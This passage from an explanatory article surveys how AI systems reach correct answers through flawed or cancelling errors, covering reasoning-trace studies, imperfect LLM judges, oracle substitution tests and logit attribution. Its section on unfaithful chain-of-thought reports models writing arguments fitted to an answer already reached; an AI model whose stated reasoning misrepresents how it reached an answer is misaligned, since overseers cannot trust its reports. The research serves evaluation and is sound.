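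The question format also affects how often an error still leads to a correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a result that is slightly off is wrong. GPQA questions offer four options, and a model that writes down the wrong structure for a molecule may still choose the right one. In the two models without training in long reasoning, 3 of the 75 connected errors on AIME (4%) led to a correct answer, compared with 149 of 555 (27%) on GPQA. The GPQA rate is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of those errors probably either didn't change which option the model chose or were followed by a lucky choice.

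The difference is much smaller for the three reasoning models, with 22 of 70 connected errors leading to a correct answer on AIME and 467 of 1,333 on GPQA. The 22 AIME errors are the best candidates for real cancellation in these data, because an exact numerical answer leaves little room for an error to be absorbed. Testing whether they really cancel would require repairing them one at a time.

### Errors that models correct themselves

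The unused group also includes errors that a model noticed and fixed. Of the 30 that Lee and colleagues reread, 12 belonged to an approach the model abandoned, 10 were steps it explicitly corrected, 3 depended on an assumption it later rejected, 2 were irrelevant facts and 3 were the missed connections. About a third of these "unused" errors had therefore been corrected, although a sample of 30 is too small to estimate the proportion precisely. Statements that follow from a rejected assumption may not be mistakes, since a proof by contradiction deliberately starts from a false assumption.

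Earlier research on self-correction focused on what models do after reaching a first answer, when they often check it and then repeat it. Lee and colleagues found that models check individual steps about 19 times per trace and complete answers 6 times. Many of the step checks only confirm the step. When a model explicitly replaced a step, the judge considered 64% of the original steps valid and 84% of the replacements. The models therefore replaced many steps that were already right, but the changes improved the reasoning overall. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

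A model's comments on its own steps also give some indication of whether those steps are valid. The judge considered a step valid 78.1% of the time when the model commented on it favourably, 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it commented unfavourably. A reader could use these comments to decide which steps to check first, but would still need to check them, since the judge considered almost half of the criticised steps valid.

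Self-correction can also make reasoning worse. Advani asked three small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to critique their reasoning and correct it where necessary. Advani reports drops in reasoning quality of 0.14 to 0.33 standard deviations, and attributes them to small models writing text that resembles reflection without being able to check anything, which introduces new mistakes. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and Advani notes that larger models may behave differently. A "Wait" in a trace therefore doesn't prove that the model can check its work. Evaluators need evidence that the model tends to correct real errors and leave valid steps alone.

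### Studies of right answers with wrong working

*Faith and Fate* (2023) was one of the first papers to measure the problem precisely. It compares each result a model writes with the result from the correct algorithm. It then classifies the model's result as fully correct, wrong despite correct inputs, wrong because the model did the right calculation on wrong inputs, or a "restoration error", meaning a right result from a wrong calculation.

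Restoration errors were common in two of the three tasks, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. *Faith and Fate* attributes them to memorisation. That may not be the whole explanation, because many intermediate results in the number-choosing task are yes-or-no decisions, and a wrong calculation can produce the right answer to those half the time by chance.

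The same paper shows mathematically how such recoveries affect long chains of steps. Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong when its input is right, and let c be the highest probability that a step produces the right result from a wrong input. If sₙ is the probability that the result is right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers chains that were right and stayed right, and the second covers chains that were wrong and recovered by chance. As the chain gets longer, the upper limit on sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.01, this value is one in six.

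If we treat the limit as exact, we can also calculate what share of right answers come from chains that recovered from an error. After 10 steps, about 61.6% of answers are right and 59.9% of chains have no errors, so recoveries account for about 3% of the right answers. After 50 steps, 20.4% of answers are right but only 7.7% of chains have no errors, so recoveries account for about 62%. Under these assumptions, the longer the chain, the more likely it is that a right answer has errors in the steps behind it. The calculation leaves out deliberate self-correction, so it doesn't predict what today's reasoning models will do.

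In 2025, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for restoration errors, which it defines as mistakes that a model later corrects without saying so. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 23,000 questions in mathematics and physics. A language model then judged which steps were wrong, whether the answer relied on them, and whether a later step silently corrected them. It flagged between 0% and 2.1% of correct answers, depending on the model and the question set. The researchers thought these cases were probably due to memorisation.

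One of the flagged solutions looks like a real cancellation. In the question, Marge has 8 healthy plants left in her garden. She pulls up two weeds but lets one weed grow because she likes its flowers, so she ends up with 9 plants. Gemini 1.5 Pro also answered 9, but it left out the flowering weed and added a strangled plant, on the assumption that Marge had revived it by weeding. The two errors cancelled. The judge flagged the added plant for the wrong reason, arguing that the total should have been 10 or 11. The question came from a public training set, so the model may also have memorized the answer and written working to fit it.

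Judges' mistakes like this one are a reason to have people check the reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators read solutions by Llama and Qwen models to competition problems. The annotators counted a correct answer as a "false positive" if the solution skipped an essential step, broke a rule of logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. The definition explicitly covers calculation errors that other errors offset, but annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. The count therefore leaves out some absorbed errors, and it includes solutions that only skip an essential step. Wang and colleagues found false positives in every kind of model, problem set and sampling method they examined. They also tested three language models as judges against the human labels,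 and even GPT-4o did poorly.

Generating more solutions and choosing among them didn't remove the issue. It was worst under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem properly but has a 2% chance per attempt of reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. Over 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once, which is enough for pass@100 to count the problem as solved.

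### Why the highest percentages need care

Two studies from 2026 give much higher figures than the 16% of correct physics solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found a mistake, but they measure different things. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that a model should answer from supplied passages. They call a step unfaithful if it contradicts the passages or makes a claim the passages don't support. In their test set, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer.

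Even if half of the traces with an unfaithful step reach the right answer, the share of correct answers that contain such a step can be much smaller. Suppose 100 traces contain an unfaithful step and 50 of these reach the right answer, while 900 traces contain none and 800 of these reach the right answer. Only 50 of the 850 correct answers, or about 6%, then contain an unfaithful step.

The figure also can't be read as a rate for ordinary use, because the traces Pham and colleagues chose aren't typical. They started with 160,000 traces by ten models and had three language models judge every step. They then selected 437 traces on which the judges disagreed, to make a hard test for future judges. Human annotators labelled those traces and agreed well with one another, so the labels are trustworthy.

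A step can be unfaithful in this sense and still be true, as when a model adds a correct birth date from memory that the passages don't mention. This is an error if the model was told to use only the passages, but not if the step is judged by whether it's true. The 49.5% figure also doesn't show whether the model used the unfaithful step to reach its answer.

In Advani's study, three small models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of correct answers had what Advani calls fundamentally flawed reasoning. This label is based on automatic scores from three language models, which rated each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong). Advani classed reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

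The 0.8 threshold is stricter for short traces than for long ones. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step averages 0.75, so it counts as flawed. A ten-step trace with two completely wrong steps averages exactly 0.8, so it doesn't, even if the two errors cancelled and the answer depended on both. Neither trace would count as flawed at a threshold of 0.7, and both would at 0.9. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but the 50–69% range applies only to that threshold.

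The score also ignores whether a flawed step contributed to the answer. The three judges agreed fairly well on a sample of 500 steps, but agreement among language models doesn't show that they were right. The range is good evidence that small models' written reasoning is often poor, but we can learn very little from it about how often their errors cancel.

### Proofs that a program can check

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) ask models for proofs in a very simple formal language, so that they can check every inference with a program instead of relying on a judge's opinion. The program tolerates small deviations in notation and reports the first serious error. Because the proof is itself the answer, a proof with two wrong inferences fails even if the errors offset each other and its last line is true.

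Such tests show that models with similar scores on final answers can differ widely in their ability to write a valid argument. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with short answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of the proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. These results don't show how many of the MATH-500 answers came from bad reasoning, because the proofs are a different task and use notation that some models may handle badly.

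Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when they see it by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* similarly reports that the strongest models it studied recognised their own illogical leaps, such as the one from n = 2 to every larger n, when they saw them in a new conversation. A model can therefore have the ability to detect an error without using it while solving the problem, and that unused ability is not enough to meet the competence standard.

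The leaps also tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers had models solve these problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a leap, compared with 18.8% across all problems. A model may therefore reach the right answer this way repeatedly on the same question, so repeated success on that question is weak evidence that the model can solve similar ones.

### Adjusting for an imperfect judge

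Formal checking works only for problems that people can express formally, so most evaluators will still need a judge that makes mistakes. They can adjust the total if they know its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the judge flags. The estimate is then

true cases = flagged cases × precision / recall.

Suppose a judge with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 flags flawed reasoning in 30 of 200 correct answers, or 15%. Of those 30 answers, 30 × 0.8 = 24 actually have flawed reasoning. These are 60% of all the correct answers with flawed reasoning, so the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40, or 20% of the correct answers. The unadjusted 15% is too low because the judge missed 16 answers with flawed reasoning and wrongly flagged only 6.

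The adjustment doesn't identify the other 16 flawed answers. They are among the 170 that the judge passed, so an answer that passes still has about a 9% chance of being flawed.

Measuring recall requires people to check some of the answers the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged. Lee and colleagues checked only flagged steps, so their check gives precision (61% if only clear errors count, 80% if partial ones count too) but not recall. Without recall, nobody can use the check to adjust their totals.

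Recall is often uncertain even when it has been measured. If people identified 20 flawed answers and the judge had caught 12 of them, the measured recall would be 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.81. The estimate of 40 flawed answers would then become a range of about 30 to 67, which an evaluator should report. The sample that people check should also consist of correct answers to similar questions, because a judge that easily finds the mistake behind a wrong answer may miss a mistake that leaves the final answer correct.

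The adjusted total still counts answers with flawed reasoning, whether or not their errors cancelled. To estimate how often errors cancelled, the evaluator has to take some confirmed cases and repair their errors one at a time, as in the pencil example.

### When the written steps are not the real ones

All these methods assume that a model reached its answer through the steps it wrote, which may not be true. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whereas Pham and colleagues call a step faithful if the supplied passages support it. A model could misread a passage and accurately write down the misreading, or write a well-supported step that had no influence on its answer.

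*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tests for unfaithful reasoning with pairs of opposite questions. Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model's written reasoning compared the hemispheres, and it correctly answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly answered no, with the reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. The pair suggests that a tendency to answer no came first and the model produced an argument to fit, even though each argument on its own looks like the reason for the answer.

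The researchers applied this test to 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards yes or no. By this strict measure, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They also found partial signs of the bias inside models before the written reasoning began. But they caution that changing a question's wording might just change which facts a model recalls, so they haven't established that the answer came first in every case.

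Lee and colleagues found less clear evidence for the same conclusion. They hid one step at a time in traces from two models and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in later steps. These effects predicted the connections between steps in the text hardly better than a rule that linked each step to the ones just before it. This may mean that the models didn't use the steps in the way the text suggests, or that hiding steps is a crude way to measure influence.

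How to classify an error depends on whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer. If Gemini 1.5 Pro remembered that Marge ends up with 9 plants, its two written errors didn't affect the answer, so they are unused errors that only appear to cancel. A model might also calculate two wrong values that cancel, without writing them down, and then write out correct steps. Checking the written steps would wrongly count a cancellation in the first case and miss one in the second.

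For this reason, traces are more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for certifying it, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also concludes. If a step leading to the answer is wrong, the written argument doesn't support the answer. A trace with no wrong steps is some evidence of sound reasoning, but the model may have made errors that it never wrote down.

An evaluator can learn more about how the model reached its answer by changing a step in the written working and letting the model continue. In the pencil example, the evaluator could change the first result from 278 to 288, leave the misreading of 38 as 28 in the text, and have the model finish the working many times. If it usually answers 52, it is using the written numbers, and the two slips did cancel in the original. If it keeps answering 50 without mentioning a correction, the answer probably doesn't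 come from the written working.

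## Separating the errors of connected subsystems

An evaluator can test connected subsystems for cancelling errors directly, by supplying correct intermediate values and observing whether the final output gets better or worse. The braking module gets its distance only from the estimator, so changing that number changes the module's input. Editing a step in a written solution is a much less certain test, because the model may not use the written steps.

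### Correcting each part alone, then both together

This method is called oracle substitution. The evaluator replaces one component's output with the correct value and observes what the whole system then does. The oracle is whatever supplies the correct value, such as a laser rangefinder, a person or a trusted reference model. To test two connected components for cancellation, an evaluator would take these steps:

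1. Run the unchanged system on a set of cases and record its final outputs.
2. Replace the first component's output with the correct value, leave the second component as it is, and run the same cases again.
3. Restore the first component, replace the second component's output with what it should have produced from the input it received, and run the cases a third time.
4. Correct both components and run the cases a fourth time.
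5. Compare the four outputs case by case.

For an obstacle 50 m away, the fixed-offset car would give these distances:

| | Braking module as it is | Braking module corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator as it is | 50 m (0% error) | 45 m (−10%) |
| Estimator corrected | 55.6 m (+11.1%) | 50 m (0%) |

Either correction alone makes the output worse, and the two together do not. This combination is the signature of cancellation.

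The corrected braking module outputs 45 m in the top row because it is specified to pass on the number it receives. If the evaluator replaced its output with the true distance, the result would be 50 m whatever the estimator output, and the test would not show how the modules interact.

Testing one part at a time gives misleading results. If an engineer only swaps in a perfect estimator, the car brakes too late, and the engineer may conclude that the old estimator was better. If the engineer instead removes only the stray multiplication, the car brakes too early, and the engineer may conclude that the multiplication belongs there. Either conclusion would leave a real error in the system. The same thing can happen after release, when upgrading one part makes the system worse.

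If the output is simply right or wrong, the four runs can also separate cancellation from other outcomes. Here A and B are two components that both contain an error:

| What the errors do | Neither corrected | Only A corrected | Only B corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cancel | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A's error hides B's, but would be harmless alone | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
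| Neither changes the answer | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Only A's error changes the answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Either error alone spoils the answer, and so do both together | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The second row is easy to overlook. Suppose a car should brake for anything closer than 60 m, but its braking module has the wrong threshold and brakes only below 48 m. An obstacle is 50 m away and the estimator reports 45 m, so the car correctly brakes. It would not brake if only the estimate were corrected to 50 m, but with the correct threshold it would brake at either reading. The estimator's error hides the module's, but not the other way round. An engineer who corrected only the threshold would therefore see no change and could easily miss that the car had been braking correctly because of the estimator's error.

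Unused, absorbed and corrected errors all produce the third row, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart. If the answer is still wrong with both components corrected, either the system has another error elsewhere or the oracle supplied wrong values.

### When the errors vary from case to case

The fixed-offset car's errors match exactly at every distance, but most real errors fluctuate. Let b₁ and b₂ be the mean errors of two components, s₁ and s₂ the spreads of those errors (their standard deviations), and ρ the correlation between them. If the output error is the sum of the two, then

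mean squared error = (b₁ + b₂)² + s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂.

The first term is the square of the average error, and the other three make up the variance of the sum. Errors can therefore offset each other because their means have opposite signs, or because their fluctuations do, so that one error is unusually high whenever the other is unusually low.

Suppose the estimator's error averages −5 m and the braking module's averages +5 m, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, so the average output error is zero. If the fluctuations are unrelated (ρ = 0), the mean squared error is 4 + 4 = 8 m², and the typical error, its square root, is 2.83 m. The typical error is zero if the fluctuations are exactly opposed (ρ = −1) and 4 m if they rise and fall together (ρ = 1). A car with an average error of zero may therefore always be right or often be several metres out.

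Correcting only one component would leave the other's error, with a mean squared error of 5² + 2² = 29. The typical error would be 5.39 m, which is worse than 2.83 m, so the signature of cancellation still appears even though the errors cancel only partly.

Weaker cancellation doesn't produce the signature. If both errors have a mean of zero and a spread of 2 m, and ρ is −0.3, the typical combined error is 2.37 m. Unrelated errors would give 2.83 m, so the two errors partly offset each other. But correcting either one reduces the typical error to 2 m. When the spreads are equal and the means are zero, correcting one error increases the typical error only if ρ is below −0.5.

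A more sensitive measure uses all four runs. The evaluator takes the mean squared error of the unchanged system, subtracts the mean squared error from each run with one subsystem corrected, and adds the mean squared error from the run with both corrected. If the subsystems' errors add, the result is 2(b₁b₂ + ρs₁s₂), which is negative whenever the errors offset each other on average. It is −50 in the example with means of −5 and +5, and −2.4 in the example with ρ = −0.3.

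Even this measure can miss cancellation in single cases. It is zero for the lucky car, whose two errors are independent whole numbers from −5 to +5, and correcting either module would reduce the typical error from 4.47 m to 3.16 m. But in 10 of the 121 possible pairs of errors, two nonzero errors add up to zero, so correcting just one of them would make a correct distance wrong. The last step of the test therefore compares outputs case by case. Most published experiments report averages, which limits what they can show about cancellation.

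### People as the source of correct values

When no instrument can measure the right intermediate value, people can sometimes supply it. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used paid online workers to troubleshoot a system that captions photographs. The system has three components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the picture, and a reranker chooses the caption that fits the picture best. Workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, the system continued from the corrected output, and other workers rated the resulting captions.

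Nushi and colleagues credit the method of replacing components with people to Parikh and Zitnick, who used it in 2011 to measure how much each imperfect part limited a system's performance. Nushi and colleagues added a way to compare possible repairs, alone and in combination, before anyone spends months building them. Their most expensive set of corrections cost $1,850.

| Corrections | Satisfactory captions |
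|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most corrections improved the captions. Fully correcting each of the three components separately added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and correcting all three together added 29.1. On average, the errors in this system mostly made captions worse instead of offsetting one another.

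Correcting the activities was the exception, because it slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, both by itself and when added to the object corrections. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which couldn't form sensible captions from some of the corrected verbs and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The drop of 0.7 percentage points is 7 images in 1,000 and could be due to chance. But the ratings for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5, which makes a real effect somewhat more plausible.

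One of Nushi and colleagues' examples comes close to cancellation. The detector's word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. The false word had apparently prevented a worse mistake. Nushi and colleagues call this "non-monotonic error", meaning that improving a component can make the system worse. The term covers more than cancellation, since the original output may already have been wrong.

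Cancelling errors can only explain captions that were good before any correction, so an evaluator would look for them among the 57.8%. Nushi and colleagues found that some corrections slightly lowered the scores in this group. But they had selected these images because the first ratings were high, and a second round of ratings would tend to be a little lower even if nothing had changed. They report results for no correction, for each component corrected alone and for all three corrected together, but not for pairs. An evaluator needs the results for pairs to find out which two errors offset each other.

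The reranker's result is also less informative than it looks, because the reranker's job is to choose the best available caption. Correcting it can hardly make the output worse, whatever the earlier components did. When the last component is defined directly in terms of the right answer, correcting it can improve the score but can't reveal cancellation.

### Supplying right and wrong intermediate answers to language models

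Language models accept intermediate results as text, so researchers can run a similar test by adding them to the prompt. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) broke university science problems into the steps of the instructors' solutions. They found that supplying a single correct intermediate answer can raise final accuracy nearly as much as supplying a long series of sub-questions. The models could often do individual steps when asked, but had trouble producing and keeping the right intermediate results over a long solution.

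Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, also supplied wrong intermediate answers. They tested 12 models that accept images or video as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ten kinds of task. In one, the model has to give the total shown by several dice, which requires finding the dice, recognising which face of each is on top, counting the dots and adding the counts. Hu and colleagues call these steps "unit tasks". A unit task's prerequisites are the other unit tasks it relies on. The benchmark has 1,144 problems and over 33,000 unit-task questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one.

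They compared accuracy on each step under three conditions:

- With no help, the model has to work out the prerequisites itself.
- With correct prerequisites, the prompt includes the right answer to every prerequisite, and sometimes marks on the image as well.
- With incorrect prerequisites, the prompt includes a wrong answer to every prerequisite. Numerical answers are wrong by a small amount, so that they remain believable.

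These are the average results for the 30 steps that have prerequisites:

| Type of step | No help | Correct prerequisites | Incorrect prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.590 | 0.796 | 0.446 |
| Spatial | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.439 |
| Temporal | 0.460 | 0.614 | 0.414 |
| Cognitive | 0.406 | 0.721 | 0.445 |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive steps such as counting, arithmetic and finding causes. Giving them correct prerequisites removed just over half of those errors, which suggests that many apparent reasoning failures began as failures to see or track something. Most spatial and temporal errors remained, so there the models struggled mainly with the steps themselves.

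If errors in the prerequisites often cancelled errors in the step being tested, correct prerequisites would lower accuracy, as a perfect estimator does in the fixed-offset car. Hu and colleagues found that correct prerequisites raised accuracy in all 48 combinations of model and step type. This is good evidence that, on these tasks, such cancellation is not common enough to outweigh the benefit of correct information, but it doesn't rule cancellation out. For example, if correct prerequisites fixed 20 wrong answers out of 100 answers and spoiled 5 right ones, accuracy would still rise by 15 percentage points.

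Errors in two prerequisites can also cancel. Suppose a model counts 3 dots on a die that shows 4, and 6 dots on a die that shows 5. Its total of 9 is right. Correcting only the first count makes the total one too high, and correcting only the second makes it one too low. If the prompt supplies both correct counts, the total stays right and the evaluator sees no change. The evaluator can therefore look for cancelling errors by checking whether accuracy drops after correcting one prerequisite alone and recovers after correcting all of them.

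Hu and colleagues corrected prerequisites one at a time, but the score they report can't show when a correction lowers accuracy. It gives the fraction of failures that a single correction repairs, and they set it to zero whenever the correction makes accuracy worse. The score works well for its intended purpose, which is to find the most useful corrections. The single most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them, and it often wasn't the one the models found hardest. To look for cancellation, someone would have to go back to the results for individual problems and not set the negative effects to zero.

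On the cognitive steps, by contrast, incorrect prerequisites unexpectedly raised accuracy slightly, and did so for 10 of the 12 models. The prompt also contains the prerequisite questions, which show the model how to break the problem down, and this explains the gain better than cancelling errors do. When Hu and colleagues gave two of the models the questions without any answers, overall accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Wrong numbers that are close to the truth may also carry some useful information. An added error could in principle offset one the model was already making, but Hu and colleagues drew most of the wrong answers at random, so these answers would offset the model's own errors only by luck.

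Other researchers have applied the same idea to AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many successive actions. Hu and colleagues' survey of this work includes *DoVer*, *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay*, all from 2026. These methods edit an intermediate output in the record of a run, or rerun the agent from that point, to find out which step made it fail. They start from failed runs, so they miss the cancelled errors hidden in successful ones. An evaluator could use the same tools to correct one wrong step in a successful run and check whether the agent then fails.

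### What software testers know about hidden errors

Software testers have studied right outputs with wrong internal values for much longer, as the strong form of coincidental correctness.

To find such cases, Abou Assi and colleagues placed a check at each Java defect they studied to compare the value the faulty code produced with the value the repaired code would have produced. About 30% of the tests that called the method containing the defect passed despite a corrupted state.

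Measured rates in the earlier studies that Jahangirova and colleagues collected range from 7.4% to 78%, partly because researchers used different programs and definitions, and often planted the faults themselves. In an extreme case from an earlier study, described by Abou Assi and colleagues, a fault planted in one program corrupted its state in 3,133 of 3,155 tests without changing the output.

These rates mostly reflect absorbed errors, so they don't measure how often errors cancel. Each faulty version that Abou Assi and colleagues studied contained a single defect, so there was usually no second error to offset the first. They found that tests that passed despite a corrupted state ran more code after the defect than failing tests did, including more divisions, remainders and conditional steps, which gave the error more chances to disappear.

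Planted faults can show true cancellation. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* deals with pairs of faults for which some test fails when only the first is present and passes when both are. Adding a run with only the second fault and a run of the repaired program would complete the two-by-two test. In the paper's example program, a fault in line 3 has the best chance of hiding one in line 2, because line 3 always uses the result of line 2. A fault in line 5 can hide it only when another input is even. A tester who used only even numbers for that input could find that the faults cancelled every time, although the program would fail on odd ones.

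Testers can respond to coincidental correctness by checking intermediate values as well as outputs. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend this for tests of a whole program, but not for tests of a single method. Checking every line is rarely practical. Voas and Miller, whose work Jahangirova and colleagues describe, suggested placing checks where an error is least likely to show up in the output.

The second response is to find the misleading passes and exclude them. This matters most when testers use passes and failures to locate a fault. A common formula, Tarantula, scores a line by dividing the share of failing tests that run it by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that run it. In Abou Assi and colleagues' program for finding the middle of three numbers, the only failing test and one of the five passing tests run the faulty line, so its score is 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. Without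 that passing test, the score rises to 1, the maximum. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) also shows that such passes distort this kind of score and proposes a way to detect them.

Similarly, if AI evaluators know that a correct answer depended on cancelling errors, they could exclude it from the evidence that each component works while still counting it as a success for the system.

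### Where the substitution test breaks down

Sometimes there is no correct intermediate value to substitute. Hu and colleagues dropped 323 of their 1,467 candidate problems, or 22%, because annotators couldn't settle an answer. In some, the final question was clear but an intermediate one wasn't, for example because a vehicle the model had to follow became too small or partly hidden in a later image. The problem is worse when training has fitted two components to each other and nobody has specified what should pass between them. The evaluator can still replace the value with one from a reference model, but the result then depends on which model they choose.

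Correcting one component can also make the output worse when no errors were cancelling, because the correct value may be unlike anything in the next component's training data. A braking module trained on an estimator's blurred and slightly short readings, for example, may behave badly when it receives perfect ones. Nushi and colleagues warn that later components may be tuned to suppress the errors of earlier ones, in which case cancelling errors and unfamiliar inputs could each be part of the explanation.

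The size and direction of the change can help show whether the errors were cancelling. If the fixed-offset car's errors cancel, a perfect estimator should make every distance 11.1% too long, and a partial correction that raises the estimator's output from 0.9 to 0.95 of the true distance should make every distance 5.6% too long. Errors that grow steadily with the correction, by the amount that the other component's error predicts, are good evidence of cancellation. Errors that vary erratically or change direction suggest that the component can't handle the new inputs.

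With language models, chance can also produce the signature, because the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and the corrections make no difference. Running each of the four combinations once will still give right, wrong, wrong, right about one time in 16. An evaluator therefore has to repeat each combination and compare success rates. Marking errors add to the problem. Gao and colleagues found that an automatic judge wrongly accepted about 20 of 305 responses when it compared whole solutions, but only about one when it extracted and checked just the required values.

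Another obstacle is that the number of combinations doubles with each additional component. Six components need 64 runs per case, and ten need 1,024. If the evaluator also supplies deliberately wrong values, six components need 729 runs (3⁶). Hu and colleagues avoided this by changing one prerequisite at a time while all the others shared the same condition, which takes 39 runs for six prerequisites. This leaves out most of the combinations in which exactly two are correct. An evaluator looking for cancelling pairs among six components could instead run the unchanged system, each single correction and each pair of corrections, for a total of 22 runs, but would miss errors that cancel only in groups of three or more.

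Measuring the values that pass between components can reduce the number of combinations to try. People who diagnose faulty circuits usually assume that one fault is very unlikely to compensate for another, so they conclude that every component that contributed to a correct output is working. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022) drops this assumption. A wrong output still means that at least one contributing component is broken, but a correct output means that either none are broken or at least two are, with faults that compensate for each other.

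In the fixed-offset car, a correct final distance therefore means that either both modules are sound or both are faulty. Measuring the 45 m passed between them rules out that both are sound. This reasoning ignores absorbed errors, where a single faulty component can still leave the output correct. The evaluator still needs the substitution test to confirm that the two errors offset each other, but only for components where a measurement has found an error.

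## Tracing offsetting contributions inside a neural network

An evaluator with full access to a neural network can measure and replace any value that passes between its layers. There is no specification for what most of these values should be, but the evaluator can still measure how much each part of the network raises or lowers the score of the right answer.

### Writing the output score as a sum

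A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at one token. Both parts take the stream as input and add their own numbers to it, so the final stream is the sum of the starting list and everything the parts added.

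To produce its output, the model divides the final stream by a scaling factor and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up the results. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this property to break a token's logit down by layer:

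logit = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / σ

Here each c is one part's contribution and σ is the scaling factor. The sum is exact for a finished run but only approximates what would happen if one part changed, because σ depends on the whole stream and later parts would receive different inputs.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is", and the only serious candidates are Canberra and Sydney. Subtracting each part's contribution to Sydney's logit from its contribution to Canberra's gives its contribution to the margin between them:

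| Part | Contribution to Canberra's margin |
|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +6.0 |
| MLP layer B, which comes later | −5.5 |
| All other parts | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.3 |

The model answers correctly, but a margin of 0.3 gives Canberra only about a 57% chance against Sydney. If B's contribution were 10% larger, the margin would be −0.25 and the model would answer Sydney.

### Why opposite signs do not prove error

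At least three explanations could fit this table. A and B might be errors that cancel, with A raising Canberra's score too much and B lowering it too much. B might instead reduce the leading answer's score on every question, which would keep the model from being overconfident. Or A and B might respond to different evidence, since Canberra is the capital but far more texts mention Sydney.

An evaluator needs a reference to tell whether either contribution is an error. If a trusted reference network had contributions of +3.0 from A and −2.5 from B, then A would be 3.0 too high and B 3.0 too low. Correcting only A would change the margin to −2.7 and the answer to Sydney, so B's error would cause a wrong answer without A's error to offset it. Correcting only B would change the margin to +3.3 and leave the answer as Canberra. If the reference network instead had contributions of +6.0 and −5.5,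 neither A nor B would be in error, but the table would be the same.

Opposing contributions are also too common to indicate that something has gone wrong. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) added up the contributions for and against tokens that had narrowly failed to become a model's output. The ratio of negative to positive contributions was within 0.02 of the ratio for a token that had merely been among the top fifty candidates. Thousands of components lower the score of every token in every context.

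Neighbouring layers often oppose each other too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the directions of what different layers add to the stream, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed the same way. The paper suggests that layers may erase information that was only briefly useful, which wouldn't be an error, or free up space for new information. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly found that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tends to erase what is already in the stream.

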